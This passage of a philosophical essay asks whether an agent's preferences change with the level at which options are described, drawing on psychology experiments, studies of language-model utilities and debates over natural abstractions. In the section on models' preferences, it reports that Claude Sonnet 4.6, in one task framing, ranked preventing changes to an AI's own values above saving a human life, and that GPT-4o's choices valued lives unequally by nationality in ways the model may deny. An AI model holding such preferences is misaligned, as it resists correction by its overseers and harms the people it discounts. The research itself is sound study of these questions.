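Descriptions can also change how likely people think an event is. In "Support Theory" (1994), Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler proposed that people judge the probability of a description rather than of the event it describes. In an unpacking effect, for example, someone may think death from "heart disease, cancer or another natural cause" is more likely than death from "natural causes", although the two are the same.

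Suppose Ann is considering a guarantee that pays £100 if her chair breaks. If she puts the chance of "any breakage" at 20 per cent, she will value the guarantee at £20 and refuse to pay £25 for it. If the carpenter instead lists split joints, cracked seats and "any other breakage", she may raise her estimate to 30 per cent and would then pay £25. But the list may have reminded her of ways a chair can break that she hadn't considered. Experiments that unpack an event into a list like this don't separate the effect of the level of description from those of memory and attention, and they measure beliefs rather than rankings of options.

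### General principles and particular cases

Abstract and concrete questions can also produce different moral judgements. In "Moral Responsibility and Determinism" (2007), Shaun Nichols and Joshua Knobe described a universe in which earlier events completely cause everything that happens, including every human decision. Most people who were asked whether anyone in that universe could be fully morally responsible said no, but most of those who read about a particular man there who murdered his family said he was fully responsible.

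The philosopher Walter Sinnott-Armstrong argues in "Abstract + Concrete = Paradox" that many philosophical puzzles arise because people find one answer compelling in the abstract and the opposite answer compelling in a concrete case. The murder story in Nichols and Knobe's experiment also adds information and provokes emotion, which they thought might explain the difference in answers. The experiment therefore does not isolate the effect of the level of description, and it asks people to judge responsibility rather than choose between options.

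A preference stated as a general principle may be consistent with the opposite preference in a particular case. Suppose someone values honesty above loyalty by 3 in nine situations out of ten, and loyalty above honesty by 10 in the tenth. On average, they value honesty more by 0.9 × 3 − 0.1 × 10 = 1.7, so they can consistently say that honesty matters more and still choose loyalty in the tenth situation. Nichols and Knobe's two answers are harder to reconcile, because if nobody in that universe can be fully responsible, the murderer can't be either.

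### Does distance make people think abstractly?

According to construal level theory in psychology, people describe things more abstractly when those things are further away in time or space, less likely, or involve people less like themselves. A guest might think of a wedding a year away as a celebration of the couple's love, but the day before, think about what to wear and how to get there from the hotel. If people also rank options differently at different levels of description, they might accept an invitation when thinking about it abstractly and regret it when thinking about the details.

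Calderon, Mac Giolla and colleagues (2025), in *Effects of Psychological Distance on Mental Abstraction*, tested the first part of this account on 11,775 participants in 78 laboratories. They randomly assigned each participant to one of the four kinds of distance and to a near or far version of it, with nearly 3,000 people for each kind. Participants then chose between a concrete and an abstract description of everyday actions. For "locking a door", the options were "putting a key in the lock" and "securing the house".

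The researchers measured each effect in standard deviations. A positive number means that distance made people choose more abstract descriptions. The tests of time and space repeated earlier studies, and the other two applied the same methods to new cases.

| Kind of distance | Near and far versions | Effect in the original study | Effect in the new study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | Tomorrow or next year | 0.92 | 0.08 |
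| Space | A new home nearby or in a distant city | 0.55 | 0.04 |
| Social | A person similar or dissimilar to the participant | None | −0.27 |
| Likelihood | A 95 or 5 per cent chance that a friend will move | None | 0.03 |

The original studies of time and space had only 32 and 68 participants. In the new study of time, people chose an average of 9.41 abstract descriptions out of 19 when they imagined next year, and 9.09 when they imagined tomorrow. The margin of error for this difference barely excluded zero, and it included zero after the researchers removed people who had failed a question about their instructions.

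The social result was the opposite of what the theory predicted, probably because the abstract descriptions also sounded more positive. People may have chosen flattering descriptions for someone like themselves. When the researchers controlled for how positive the descriptions sounded, the effect almost disappeared. In the study of time, a similar adjustment supported the theory. When both descriptions were equally positive, the odds of choosing the abstract one were about 25 per cent higher for next year than for tomorrow.

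Another project, *Empirical Audit of Construal Level Theory* (2025), repeated 20 published studies with a total of 6,513 participants. Nineteen failed to replicate, and the average effect was smaller than a correlation of 0.10. Defenders of the theory have replied to Calderon and colleagues in a commentary, *The Effect of Psychological Distance on Level of Construal*. They point to participants who were inattentive or not answering in their native language, poor translations, and weak or confusing ways of suggesting distance. They also report that a new study and a reanalysis of some of the data both found an effect of distance in time.

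The complaint about weak manipulations is hard to settle. Calderon and colleagues asked people who hadn't taken part in the study of time to rate how distant tomorrow or next year felt, and the ratings differed by about one standard deviation. But according to the commentary, such checks did not test the manipulations that participants had actually received. A small effect of time would fit most of the evidence, but a much larger one, like those reported in the early studies, looks unlikely.

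Even a large effect would show only that distance changes which description people choose. To test whether the description changes their preferences, an experimenter would have to supply one and then ask people to rank the options. The descriptions in this test also differ in more than level, since "securing the house" gives a purpose that "putting a key in the lock" leaves out. Construal level theory claims that abstraction affects behaviour, but Calderon and colleagues did not test that claim.

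### Simplifying a problem in order to plan

People also change how they represent a problem to suit their goals. Ho, Abel and colleagues (2021), in *People construct simplified mental representations to plan*, propose that a person forms a simplified version of a task and uses it to plan. In their theory of value-guided construal, a good simplification takes little effort to keep in mind but still leads to a plan that works well in the real task. This resembles the way Aronowitz's designer chooses a state space for a robot in a hedge maze.

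Suppose someone has to cross a room with a table in the way and a bookcase against the far wall. Forgetting the table adds five steps, forgetting the bookcase adds none, and keeping either in mind takes as much effort as one step. The total extra effort, measured in steps, is 5 if they think of neither, 1 if they think only of the table, 6 if they think only of the bookcase, and 2 if they think of both. Unless they want a book, it is therefore best to think only of the table.

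Someone may represent a room differently tomorrow but still want to cross it with as little effort as possible. So evidence that people change their representations doesn't by itself show that they change how they rank options. They may rank two plans wrongly if their representation leaves out something important, but this is a mistake by their own standards.

Later work suggests that people don't always choose the simplification that best suits their goal. In *How attention simplifies mental representations for planning*, a follow-up study with mazes, early visual attention also influenced what people represented. People were faster on trials where their representations departed from the theory's prediction. This makes it hard to separate the effects of level of description from those of attention in such experiments.

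*"Just in Time" World Modeling Supports Human Planning and Reasoning* (Chen, Cheyette and colleagues, 2026) suggests how people might find a good simplification without first examining everything. Its model starts simulating what will happen, uses the simulation to guide where it looks, and adds objects only when the simulation requires them. It makes useful predictions while representing only a small share of the objects. If people work this way, what they include depends partly on where their simulation leads, so the same values could produce different plans, as they did with Masha's two questions about lunch.

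### Coherent preferences in language models

Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, can answer far more questions than a human participant. In *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mazeika, Yin and colleagues asked 23 of them to choose between two outcomes at a time, drawn from a list of 500 that included receiving a kayak and a 10 per cent fall in global poverty. The models included GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Grok-2 and several versions of Llama and Qwen. For most experiments, the researchers asked each question ten times and presented the options in both orders.

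They then looked for a utility function that fitted the answers. Each outcome *x* received an average utility μ(*x*) and a variance σ²(*x*), which allows for inconsistent answers. The probability that a model prefers *x* to *y* is then

P(*x* over *y*) = Φ[(μ(*x*) − μ(*y*)) / √(σ²(*x*) + σ²(*y*))],

where Φ converts a distance on the bell curve into a probability. If the averages differ by 1 and each variance is 0.5, for example, the model should choose the better outcome about 84 per cent of the time.

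Larger models fitted this pattern better. In the largest, fewer than 1 per cent of sampled triples of outcomes formed a cycle. This is good evidence that the answers weren't random, but a model could have no cycles within any single level and still be inconsistent across levels, like the agent choosing Ann's chair.

Combining answers across descriptions can also hide a conflict. If a model chose to keep the chair nine times out of ten under one description and to repair it nine times out of ten under another, the combined answers would make it look indifferent. Mazeika and colleagues instead combined answers across the two orders in which the options could be listed, which is easier to justify. They found that models often express indifference by always choosing "A" or always choosing "B", so averaging over both orders measures their preferences better.

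The researchers also checked whether preferences stayed similar when they changed how they asked. They translated the questions into other languages, added typing errors, reworded the request, relabelled the options and put unrelated software logs before the questions. GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini gave similar rankings throughout. None of these changes made the outcomes more or less abstract.

One of their experiments does compare levels. "A Democrat wins the U.S. presidency in 2028" is a coarse outcome, and a win by a particular Democrat is a finer one. By Jeffrey's rule, the coarse outcome should be worth the probability-weighted average of the finer ones. Models with higher scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, tended to value the coarse outcome closer to this average, with a correlation of about −0.68 between MMLU score and error.

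Of these studies of language models, this one comes closest to isolating the level of description, but it can't fully separate values from beliefs. A model may value the coarse outcome wrongly, or it may assume different odds when it considers the party than when it considers the candidates. The test is also easy to pass when the model values the candidates similarly. If three candidates are worth 1, 1.2 and 1.4, every possible average lies between 1 and 1.4, so a model can come close without averaging. A case like the cholesterol drug, where the two possibilities are worth +10 and −10, would be a harder test.

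Fitted utilities predicted free-form answers less well. One question was which painting the model would save from a fire in a particular museum. The largest models chose the option with the highest fitted utility a little over 60 per cent of the time. The difference could reflect a change of preference, but a model answering freely must also generate the options itself.

### The same choice in a different task

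Later researchers found larger changes when they gave the models a reason for choosing. In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) asked five models to make the same choices with no task and while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script. The models were Llama-3.1-8B, Llama-3.3-70B, Qwen3-30B, Mistral Small 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Each could reason briefly within the task before choosing.

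In the first experiment, the models compared 15 countries on six traits, including which had "better vibes" and which was more democratic. For each model and trait, the researchers compared the choices made in every pair of tasks, which gave 300 comparisons. They found statistically significant differences in 37 per cent of them. The share was 40 per cent for subjective traits and 31 per cent for the two with a factual answer.

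Controls on Llama-3.3-70B tested whether ordinary variation could explain the inconsistency. Rewording the question produced significant differences in 3 of 30 tests, and changing the setting that controls randomness did so in 8 of 150. Changing the task did so in 22 of 60. A model can therefore be fairly stable when a question is reworded and still change its answer when the task changes.

The second experiment used 50 outcomes similar to those Mazeika and colleagues used. The overall order changed little between tasks, with an average rank correlation of 0.96, but on average 60.8 per cent of outcomes changed rank significantly between at least one pair of tasks. Both results can be true because a model may always rank saving a life above receiving money, and receiving money above debt, but reorder outcomes within each group. When the task was a school essay, for six of seven world regions,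 Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked preventing a change to an AI's own values above preventing one death there. It did so for two regions when the task was a video script and for none in the other three conditions.

The strength of preferences changed too. The researchers divided one outcome's utility by another's in each of the five conditions, then compared the largest ratio with the smallest. For the median pair of outcomes, the largest was 2.47 times the smallest. This probably overstates the typical change, because it compares the extremes of five noisy estimates. Between two conditions, the ratio changed by a factor of 1.55 on average. Ratios are also very sensitive when the second utility is close to zero. If it rises from 0.1 to 0.2 while the first stays at 2, the ratio falls from 20 to 10, although the preferences have changed little.

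Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the most sensitive model overall and Llama-3.1-8B the least. Greater capability may therefore make preferences more coherent within one task without making them more stable between tasks, although five models are too few to establish a trend. Trhlik and colleagues also cite Anthropic's April 2026 report on a newer model, Claude Mythos Preview. The report found that the model's preferences shifted substantially depending on who asked and how, but it covered only a narrow set of choices about AI welfare.

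None of this evidence isolates the effect of the level of description, because a Reddit post and a school essay also differ in readers, style and purpose. A model may also choose what it expects the user to want, and the evidence doesn't distinguish this from a change in the model's own preferences. On Broome's account, recommending a country to schoolchildren and recommending it on Reddit might be different outcomes, which a consistent agent could value differently.

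### What models say they value

Some studies of language models compare general statements of value with choices in particular situations. *Alignment Revisited* (2025) makes general questions, such as ones about risk or fairness, more concrete by adding context. According to the literature survey in *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making* (2026), Gu and colleagues found substantial differences between the preferences models stated and those their choices revealed. Mazeika and colleagues suggest something similar about GPT-4o, whose choices implied that it valued one Japanese life about as much as ten American lives. They note that the model may deny valuing people differently by country if asked outright.

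These differences are difficult to interpret. A model that says honesty matters more than loyalty may mean that it does on average, and can then choose loyalty in an unusual case without contradicting itself. But a model that says nationality does not affect the value of a life leaves no room for exceptions. Choices that favor some nationalities would contradict that statement, unless the extra details explained them. The model may also have learned to state a principle that plays no part in its choices. It would then have one ranking that it describes inaccurately, rather than two rankings.

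Asking for a longer answer can also change the result. *Do Language Models Think Consistently* (2025) compared the values behind models' short decisions about everyday dilemmas with those they expressed in longer answers, and found low correlations. Training models to follow particular values improved the match, but the match also varied with the number of arguments the researchers requested. This comparison can't separate the effect of the level of description from the effects of length and of new reasons that the model produces as it writes. *From Stability to Inconsistency* (2025) tested wording rather than level, and found that asking a moral question in several phrasings revealed inconsistencies that a single phrasing would miss.

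### Testing the agent in the chair example

None of these experiments tests an agent with separate values at the levels of molecules, objects and agents. The lottery experiments change how finely people divide a prize, but money is the only thing to value. The studies of abstract principles and different writing tasks involve more than one value, but they also change things other than the level of description.

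A direct test could use Ann's chairs. The experimenter would give every participant, human or machine, all nine scores and check that they understood which scores belonged to which chair. Participants would then answer a question that described the chairs by original wood for some, by sturdiness for others, and by Ann's liking for the rest. They would need all the scores first because a description like "the chair with sturdiness 0.9" doesn't include how much original wood the chair contains.

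The experimenter would have to ask participants which chair they would choose overall. If the question were which chair had the best wood, different answers would show only that participants could read the table. The experimenter would also need to word the question several ways within each vocabulary, a control like the one Trhlik and colleagues used. If the choice changed much more between vocabularies than between wordings, the vocabulary would probably be responsible, though it might influence the choice by directing attention to one row of scores.

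Each participant could then see the same choice in the other two vocabularies. Those who couldn't defend changing their minds might settle on one ranking, as Birnbaum's participants mostly did once the gambles were easy to compare. A participant who agreed that the chairs were the same but kept choosing differently depending on the vocabulary would be much closer to the agent Bermúdez describes.

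## Whether the world offers one privileged level

Even if people and language models rank options differently at different levels, the structure of the world might make one of those levels privileged. Supporters of the natural abstraction hypothesis have given the best-developed argument for this. But much more argument is needed to get from the claim that some variables are natural to the conclusion that the ranking at one level should prevail, and critics have objected to steps in between.

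### Natural between which parts?

A variable is a natural latent only relative to some division of the world into parts. Wentworth and Lorell assume that two agents can agree on how to divide what they observe, but leave open which division that should be.

For temperature, the choice matters a lot. The average energy of motion of the molecules in a gas is proportional to its temperature, so an observer can estimate the temperature by averaging the energies of a sample of molecules. But individual molecules vary widely. In a simple gas, an estimate from *N* molecules has a typical error of √(2/(3*N*)) as a share of the true value. At room temperature, about 300 kelvin, the error is about 245 kelvin for one molecule and a quarter of a kelvin for a chunk of a million. Temperature is therefore very nearly a natural latent between two large chunks of gas, but not between two single molecules,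 because neither molecule determines it.

Other divisions make other variables natural, and these can belong to different levels:

| Parts compared | Roughly natural between them | Level |
|---|---|---|
| Two large chunks of gas, far apart | Temperature | Bulk matter |
| One molecule now and an hour later | Which atoms it contains | Molecules |
| What Ann says about a chair and how often she sits in it | How much she likes it | Agents |

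In the second row, collisions scramble the molecule's position and speed within the hour but leave its atoms together. Which facts carry over also depends on the length of the interval. The chair's place in the room carries over from this morning to this evening. By the next decade, Ann will probably have moved it many times, but it will still be made of the same kind of wood.

Wentworth replies to this objection that the universe strongly favours some divisions over others. Things directly affect only their neighbours, so it makes no sense to use a variable that mixes the states of five distant patches of space, and an agent's senses wouldn't deliver them mixed in that way. He adds that how an agent describes the contents of each patch makes no difference to the information the patch contains. One critic doubts that this rules out enough. Physicists often describe a large number of particles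 by their centre of mass and each particle's distance from it, and this reasonable description mixes all the particles together.

Wentworth's reply works well against bizarre divisions, but it leaves open how large the patches should be. A molecule and a cubic millimetre of gas are both local, and choosing between them is much the same problem as choosing a level.

Supporters of the hypothesis may not want a single level. *Natural Abstractions* (2023), by Lawrence Chan, Leon Lang and Erik Jenner, summarises and criticises Wentworth's work. Its example is a computer, which can be described by its electrons, by the voltages at points on its chips, or as an idealised logical circuit. Each description leaves out almost everything in the one before but usually still predicts what the computer will do. In this version of the hypothesis, different minds learn different parts of the same fairly small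 collection of abstractions. One mind might track a gear's angle and speed and another its temperature, but none would track the jiggling of a particular atom inside it.

On this account, an agent that values the motion of one atom in the gear values something that hardly any other mind represents. But electrons, voltages and circuits could all be in the collection, so an agent with values at each of those levels would still have three rankings.

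### Systems with no natural variable

Some systems have no natural latent for a given division, even approximately. Suppose Ann's sister and niece are each equally likely to like or dislike the chair, and they agree 80 per cent of the time. Ann might care whether "the family" likes it, but nothing that varies can be determined with certainty both from the sister's opinion alone and from the niece's alone. The sister's opinion trivially mediates between the two, but someone who hears only the niece's still has 0.72 of the original one bit of uncertainty about it, and a guarantee of translation with that much error is of little use.

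The usual remedy is to use larger parts, as with the two batches of 500 die rolls. If a thousand relatives on each side of the family shared a taste in furniture, the average opinion on either side would reveal that taste quite precisely. This helps with gases, dice and large populations, but Ann has only one sister and one niece.

*Natural Abstractions* also found gaps in the theory as it stood in 2023. The theorems applied in the limit of infinitely large systems, but people abstract from finite ones. The theorems also described which information an abstraction contains but not how a mind represents it. There had been no major experiments almost two years after Wentworth announced a project to test the hypothesis. Wentworth agreed with much of this, and he also withdrew a suggestion that the information a system conserves will generally be compact enough to serve as a summary.

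The theorems he and Lorell published in 2025 fill one of these gaps by giving error bounds for finite systems. They don't show that chairs, or the other things people care about, have natural latents with small errors.

### From a shared concept to a shared ranking

Two agents can share every concept and still want different things. List represents a world described in terms of both facts and norms as a pair (*w*, *f*), where *w* is a complete description of the facts and *f* is a function that selects the worlds that are acceptable given *w*. Suppose two agents know all nine scores for Ann's chairs and every other fact about them. One accepts only worlds in which Ann keeps the old chair, and the other accepts only worlds in which she repairs it. They have the same *w* but different *f*s, so no test that uses only *w* can show which of them is right.

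List introduces these pairs to discuss moral facts, and he doesn't claim to settle whether such facts depend on ordinary ones. But he finds it hard to see why logic would allow only one *f* for each *w*. The same seems true of preferences. Whether a variable is a natural latent depends on the probabilities of observations, which are the same for both agents.

A defender can accept all this and claim only that natural latents show what a person's values are about, which is all that Wentworth's account of the pointers problem needs. But this claim doesn't imply that one level is privileged, because a utility function can take inputs from several levels at once.

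A reader of *Three Kinds Of Ontological Foundations* suggests a different virtue, which is that some ways of organising a model are easier to reason with. Two computer programs can behave identically although one is tangled and the other is clearly laid out. Even if the level that counts is the one that makes thinking easiest, that level varies with the task, as the reader's own example of a transistor shows. Electrical engineers treat a transistor as having a constant voltage, which is a helpful simplification unless the applied voltage is high enough to destroy it.

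### Levels in the sciences

The success of science might show which level is real, and one could then argue that values should follow that level. List argues for treating levels as features of reality. Scientists explain planets, photosynthesis and inflation in different vocabularies that they could hardly do without. He writes that it would be "a kind of 'miracle'" if these vocabularies worked so well and nothing in reality corresponded to them. The philosopher John Heil, whom List cites as a critic, objects that we can't simply infer the features of the world from the ways we describe it.

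If List is right, psychology and carpentry have as good a claim as chemistry to describe something real, provided they explain things equally well.

List points out that there may be no finest level, which is a problem for anyone who favours that level because everything else depends on it. A system of levels that descends forever is logically coherent, although physics may not turn out to support it. Scientists who thought they had found the smallest constituents of matter have been wrong before. Atoms turned out to contain electrons, protons and neutrons, and protons and neutrons turned out to have parts of their own. An agent that always followed its preferences at the finest level it knew would have to change its values with each discovery.

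In *Real Patterns in Physics and Beyond*, the philosopher of physics David Wallace (2024) examines how levels relate, using the example of a sealed box of fluid a few centimetres across. At one level, the box holds about 10²⁴ atoms that obey Newton's laws, and a full description takes about 6 × 10²⁴ numbers for their positions and velocities. At the other, it holds a continuous fluid that obeys the Navier–Stokes equation and is described by a few smooth functions for density, pressure and temperature. The first theory contains no fluid and the second contains no atoms, so it isn't obvious what is in the box.

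Wallace considers three common answers and finds fault with each:

1. The two theories are simply separate, and neither has authority over the other. Wallace objects that physicists have largely derived the fluid theory from the atomic one. In many cases they have even calculated a fluid's viscosity from its atoms and got the measured value.
2. The fluid is just all the atoms taken together. But atoms are isolated points in empty space and the fluid is continuous. In the clearest derivations Wallace knows, physicists identify the fluid with certain slow, large-scale waves in the distribution of atoms.
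3. Only the atoms are real, and "fluid" is a convenient way of talking. But atoms aren't fundamental either. They depend on a deeper theory, which is itself probably an approximation to something unknown. By this reasoning nothing in any confirmed theory is real, including the scientists who tested it.

The third objection matters most for Ann's chair. Someone who says that the molecular ranking should prevail because only molecules really exist has no reason to stop at molecules.

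Wallace's own answer starts from Daniel Dennett's idea of real patterns. A fluid is a pattern in the behaviour of the atoms, and it counts as real because theories that include it explain and predict so much. Wallace thinks this is incomplete because it doesn't make clear what calling a pattern "real" adds to calling it useful. He therefore puts the mathematics first. It is a mathematical fact that, under suitable conditions, certain large-scale quantities of the atomic system approximately obey the fluid equation, which doesn't involve the system's other details. He treats talk of objects as a way of putting such mathematics into words, and thinks the best words depend partly on convenience. Physicists speak of atoms at small scales and fluids at large ones, and rarely of both at once.

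Whether a system has a self-contained large-scale pattern doesn't depend on anyone's interests, which supports part of the natural abstractions view. But this doesn't establish a single privileged level, because a fluid and its atoms each have their own dynamics, and neither makes the other unreal.

### Choices in the standard examples

Margot Stakenborg argues that observers make choices even in the textbook cases. In her essay "An Ontology of Representations: Limits of Universality" (2026), she accepts the theorems about natural latents but disputes the further claim that these variables are features of reality independent of any observer, and that every capable mind will converge on them.

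Her first example is entropy, which in one standard definition depends on the number of microscopic states that fit a large-scale description. In classical physics the microscopic states form a continuum, so there are infinitely many. To get a finite number, physicists divide the space of states into small regions and count those, but classical physics doesn't determine how big the regions should be. Entropy defined from the exact probabilities of the microscopic states stays constant as a gas evolves, and it grows only when the gas is described more coarsely.

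The size of the regions matters less than this suggests. Halving it doubles the count for every large-scale state. Because entropy is proportional to the logarithm of the count, every entropy rises by the same amount, and the differences between them stay the same. The choice of large-scale variables matters more, because describing a system by its temperature and volume groups the microscopic states differently than describing it by other variables. Wentworth would answer that chaos settles this choice by destroying the information in most of the alternatives.

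Stakenborg also points out that temperature has no single microscopic basis. In a simple gas it corresponds to the average energy of moving molecules, but light, which contains no molecules, can have a temperature too. She takes this as a sign that temperature is a useful summary rather than a division already present in nature. A defender could draw the opposite conclusion, because when a gas and the light inside its container have settled to the same temperature, an observer can determine that temperature from either one. This makes temperature more redundant, and redundancy is one of the two conditions for a variable to be natural.

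Her second argument is about the limits that connect physical theories. Ray optics, which treats light as travelling in lines, doesn't emerge smoothly from wave optics as the wavelength shrinks to zero. Where many rays bunch together, as in the bright curve at the bottom of a sunlit cup, ray optics predicts infinite brightness, while wave optics predicts a finite brightness with fine fringes around it, however short the wavelength. Physicists call such a limit singular. The philosopher Robert Batterman has argued that explaining what happens near these limits requires concepts that belong to neither theory alone. Stakenborg concludes that a mind that has learned the concepts of one scale can't count on extending them smoothly to another, and that physics may always be a patchwork of theories for different scales.

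She and Wallace disagree more about emphasis than about the physics. Wallace accepts that the derivations are hard, and that deriving irreversible fluid behaviour from reversible atoms requires an extra assumption about the direction of time. But he thinks it would be inexplicable if two theories with a well-understood mathematical connection described unconnected things. The fringes follow from the equations for waves, so a singular limit doesn't break the connection. But it means that translating between levels may require new concepts, which an agent that knows only the two original vocabularies will lack.

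One of Stakenborg's examples, which bears directly on values, is whether Einstein's theory of gravity reduces to Newton's when gravity is weak. The answer depends on what "close to" means for two models of spacetime, and the philosopher Samuel Fletcher has shown that different definitions correspond to different choices of which quantities to preserve. So even physicists must decide what matters to them before they can say that one level approximates another. An agent that hopes to learn from the physics which quantities matter would have to make that choice first.

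### Do neural networks converge?

The hypothesis also makes a prediction about minds that researchers can test on neural networks. In "The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" (2024), Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed that as networks improve, their representations converge on a shared statistical model of reality, even when some networks learn from pictures and others from text.

Huh and colleagues tested this with about a thousand pictures and their captions. For each picture, they found the ten others that a vision model represented most similarly. They did the same for the captions in a language model and counted how many of the ten matched. If three match, the score is 0.3. Two unrelated models would score about 0.01 by chance. Better language models matched the vision models more closely, but the highest scores were about 0.16, far above chance but still far below 1. They left open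 whether the remaining gap is noise or a real difference.

*Natural Abstractions* reports that earlier evidence was mixed. Image networks often develop similar internal circuits, and researchers can often align the representations of one network with those of another. But some features appear in only one network. In one study of simple mathematical tasks, networks with the same design learned different representations even when trained on the same data in the same order.

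Two studies from 2025 found more convergence. In one of them, "Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings", Rishi Jha and colleagues translated between the ways different models represent text, without examples of matching pairs. In the best cases, the translated representations had a cosine similarity of 0.92 to the true ones, where 1 means the directions are identical. This is impressive evidence that the models share a structure, but all of them had learned from human writing.

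Stakenborg attributes convergence mainly to the human origin of the training data. People choose what to photograph and write about, and they build cameras and microphones to suit human senses. Networks trained on the resulting data should therefore share human concepts, whether or not those concepts reflect anything deeper. She thinks the networks' shared design, including a bias toward simple solutions, also contributes. Networks trained only on simulations of quantum mechanics might converge on concepts that have no counterpart in photographs of dogs and chairs.

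The obvious reply is that convergence should widen as the training data widen. Stakenborg answers that data from satellites, scanners and particle detectors still come from human instruments, built to measure what is important according to human theories. That is true, but it is not enough to establish her conclusion, because many instruments have failed to detect what they were built to find.

In the second study from 2025, "Universally Converging Representations of Matter Across Scientific Foundation Models", Sathya Edamadaka and colleagues compared nearly sixty models of molecules, materials and proteins. Some read chemical formulas as text and others used the positions of atoms in space. The models' representations were often closely aligned, and models that predicted the forces between atoms grew more alike as they improved. But on structures very unlike their training data, almost all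 the models produced representations that contained little information.

This fits part of Stakenborg's view, since convergence depended on the training data. It also suggests that convergence isn't confined to the scale of everyday life. If models of molecules converge on one set of concepts and models of pictures and text on another, then convergence occurs at two or more levels and gives no reason to privilege either of these two.

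How much the networks have converged depends on the measure. Fabian Gröger and colleagues showed in "Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis" (2026) that larger networks can get higher similarity scores simply because of their size. They corrected for this by comparing each score with the scores the same networks got on shuffled data, where the items no longer matched. If two networks score 0.50 on matching items and 0.45 on shuffled ones, for example, most of the apparent similarity is an artefact. After the correction, the convergence found by measures of overall structure largely disappeared. Networks for pictures and text still placed the same items close together, but not at the same distances.

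That is a serious limitation for an agent with values. Two networks might agree that a repaired chair is more like a new chair than like a sofa, but disagree about how much more. An agent that has to weigh sturdiness against sentiment needs to know how similar things are, as well as which things are most similar.

### Effective information

The neuroscientist Erik Hoel has proposed a criterion that can select one level by calculation. He and his colleagues Larissa Albantakis and Giulio Tononi set it out in "Quantifying Causal Emergence Shows That Macro Can Beat Micro" (2013). The idea is to put a system into each of its possible states equally often and measure how much its next state reveals about the state it was put into. If *p*ᵢⱼ is the probability of moving from state *i* to state *j*, *n* is the number of states, and *q*ⱼ is the average of *p*ᵢⱼ over all *i*, then the effective information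 in bits is

EI = (1/*n*) Σᵢ Σⱼ *p*ᵢⱼ log₂(*p*ᵢⱼ / *q*ⱼ).

The best level is the one with the highest value. A level's value is lower if the next state is unpredictable, or if many different states lead to the same next state.

Suppose a joint in Ann's chair has four possible arrangements of fibres. It is sound in A, B and C, and each day the fibres shift at random to one of these three with equal probability. In D it has split and stays split. At the fine level, *q*ⱼ is 1/4 for every state. A, B and C each contribute log₂(4/3) = 0.415 bits and D contributes log₂ 4 = 2 bits, so the effective information is their average, 0.81 bits. The coarse level has two states, "sound" and "split", and each always leads to itself. Its effective information is exactly 1 bit, which is higher than at the fine level.

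If the fibres never change arrangement, each of the four states leads only to itself, and the fine level scores 2 bits while the coarse level still scores 1. In an intermediate case, A, B and C each have a 90 per cent chance of staying the same from one day to the next, and otherwise change to one of the other two sound arrangements. Measured day by day, the fine level scores 1.57 bits, still more than the coarse level. After a week, the chance that the fibres are in their original arrangement is only about 55 per cent. Measured week by week, the fine level therefore scores 0.92 bits, less than the coarse level's 1. Effective information thus depends on how one divides time, as natural latents do.

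The main objection is that the coarse level scores higher only because the calculation treats the two levels differently. The experimenter puts the joint into D a quarter of the time at the fine level, but into "split" half the time at the coarse level. If the experimenter also uses D half the time at the fine level, and A, B and C a sixth of the time each, the original joint scores 1 bit at both levels. In general, when the experimenter sets the fine states in the same proportions for both levels, grouping them can lose information about the system but can't add any.

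Hoel replies with an argument from "When the Map Is Better Than the Territory" (2017), which compares a causal system to a communication channel. A channel carries its full capacity only if the sender uses the right code, and on this view a coarse description is a good code. In the first example, no choice of proportions can get more than 1 bit from the joint, and the two-state description reaches 1 bit without any adjustment. This is a sensible reason to use the coarse description to predict or control the joint, but a weaker reason to say that the coarse level causes more than the fine one.

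Frederick Eberhardt and Lin Lin Lee (2022) raise the further problem that setting a coarse variable can be ambiguous, as it was with total cholesterol. An instruction to make the joint "sound" could mean A, B or C, and in a real joint these might have different effects.

### What the criteria imply for Ann's chair

The natural latent conditions could admit all three levels in the chair example. The share of original wood stays the same from one week to the next, and sturdiness and Ann's liking may too. But whether the share of original wood qualifies depends on the division. If the carpenter replaces only the left legs, someone who examines the left half of the chair will get a very different figure from someone who examines the right half, so the share isn't natural between the halves.

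List's argument from the success of science also allows for all three levels, as long as chemistry, carpentry and psychology each explain something the others don't. Wallace's argument does much the same for molecules and chairs, although he is cautious about extending his account beyond physics. Studies of neural networks suggest that well-trained models will share concepts of molecules and of everyday objects, but none of those described here tested for anything like Ann's liking.

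Effective information is the only one of these criteria that could single out a level. If the fibres in the joint behave as in the first example, it favours "sound" and "split" over the arrangements of fibres. Suppose that, for the whole chair, the object level had more effective information than both the fibre level and the agent level. An agent that let the level with the most effective information decide would rank the chairs by sturdiness and choose the repaired one. But it would choose that chair because carpentry is good at predicting what chairs do. Ann could fully accept the calculation, use it to predict when the joint will split, and still want to keep her grandmother's wood.
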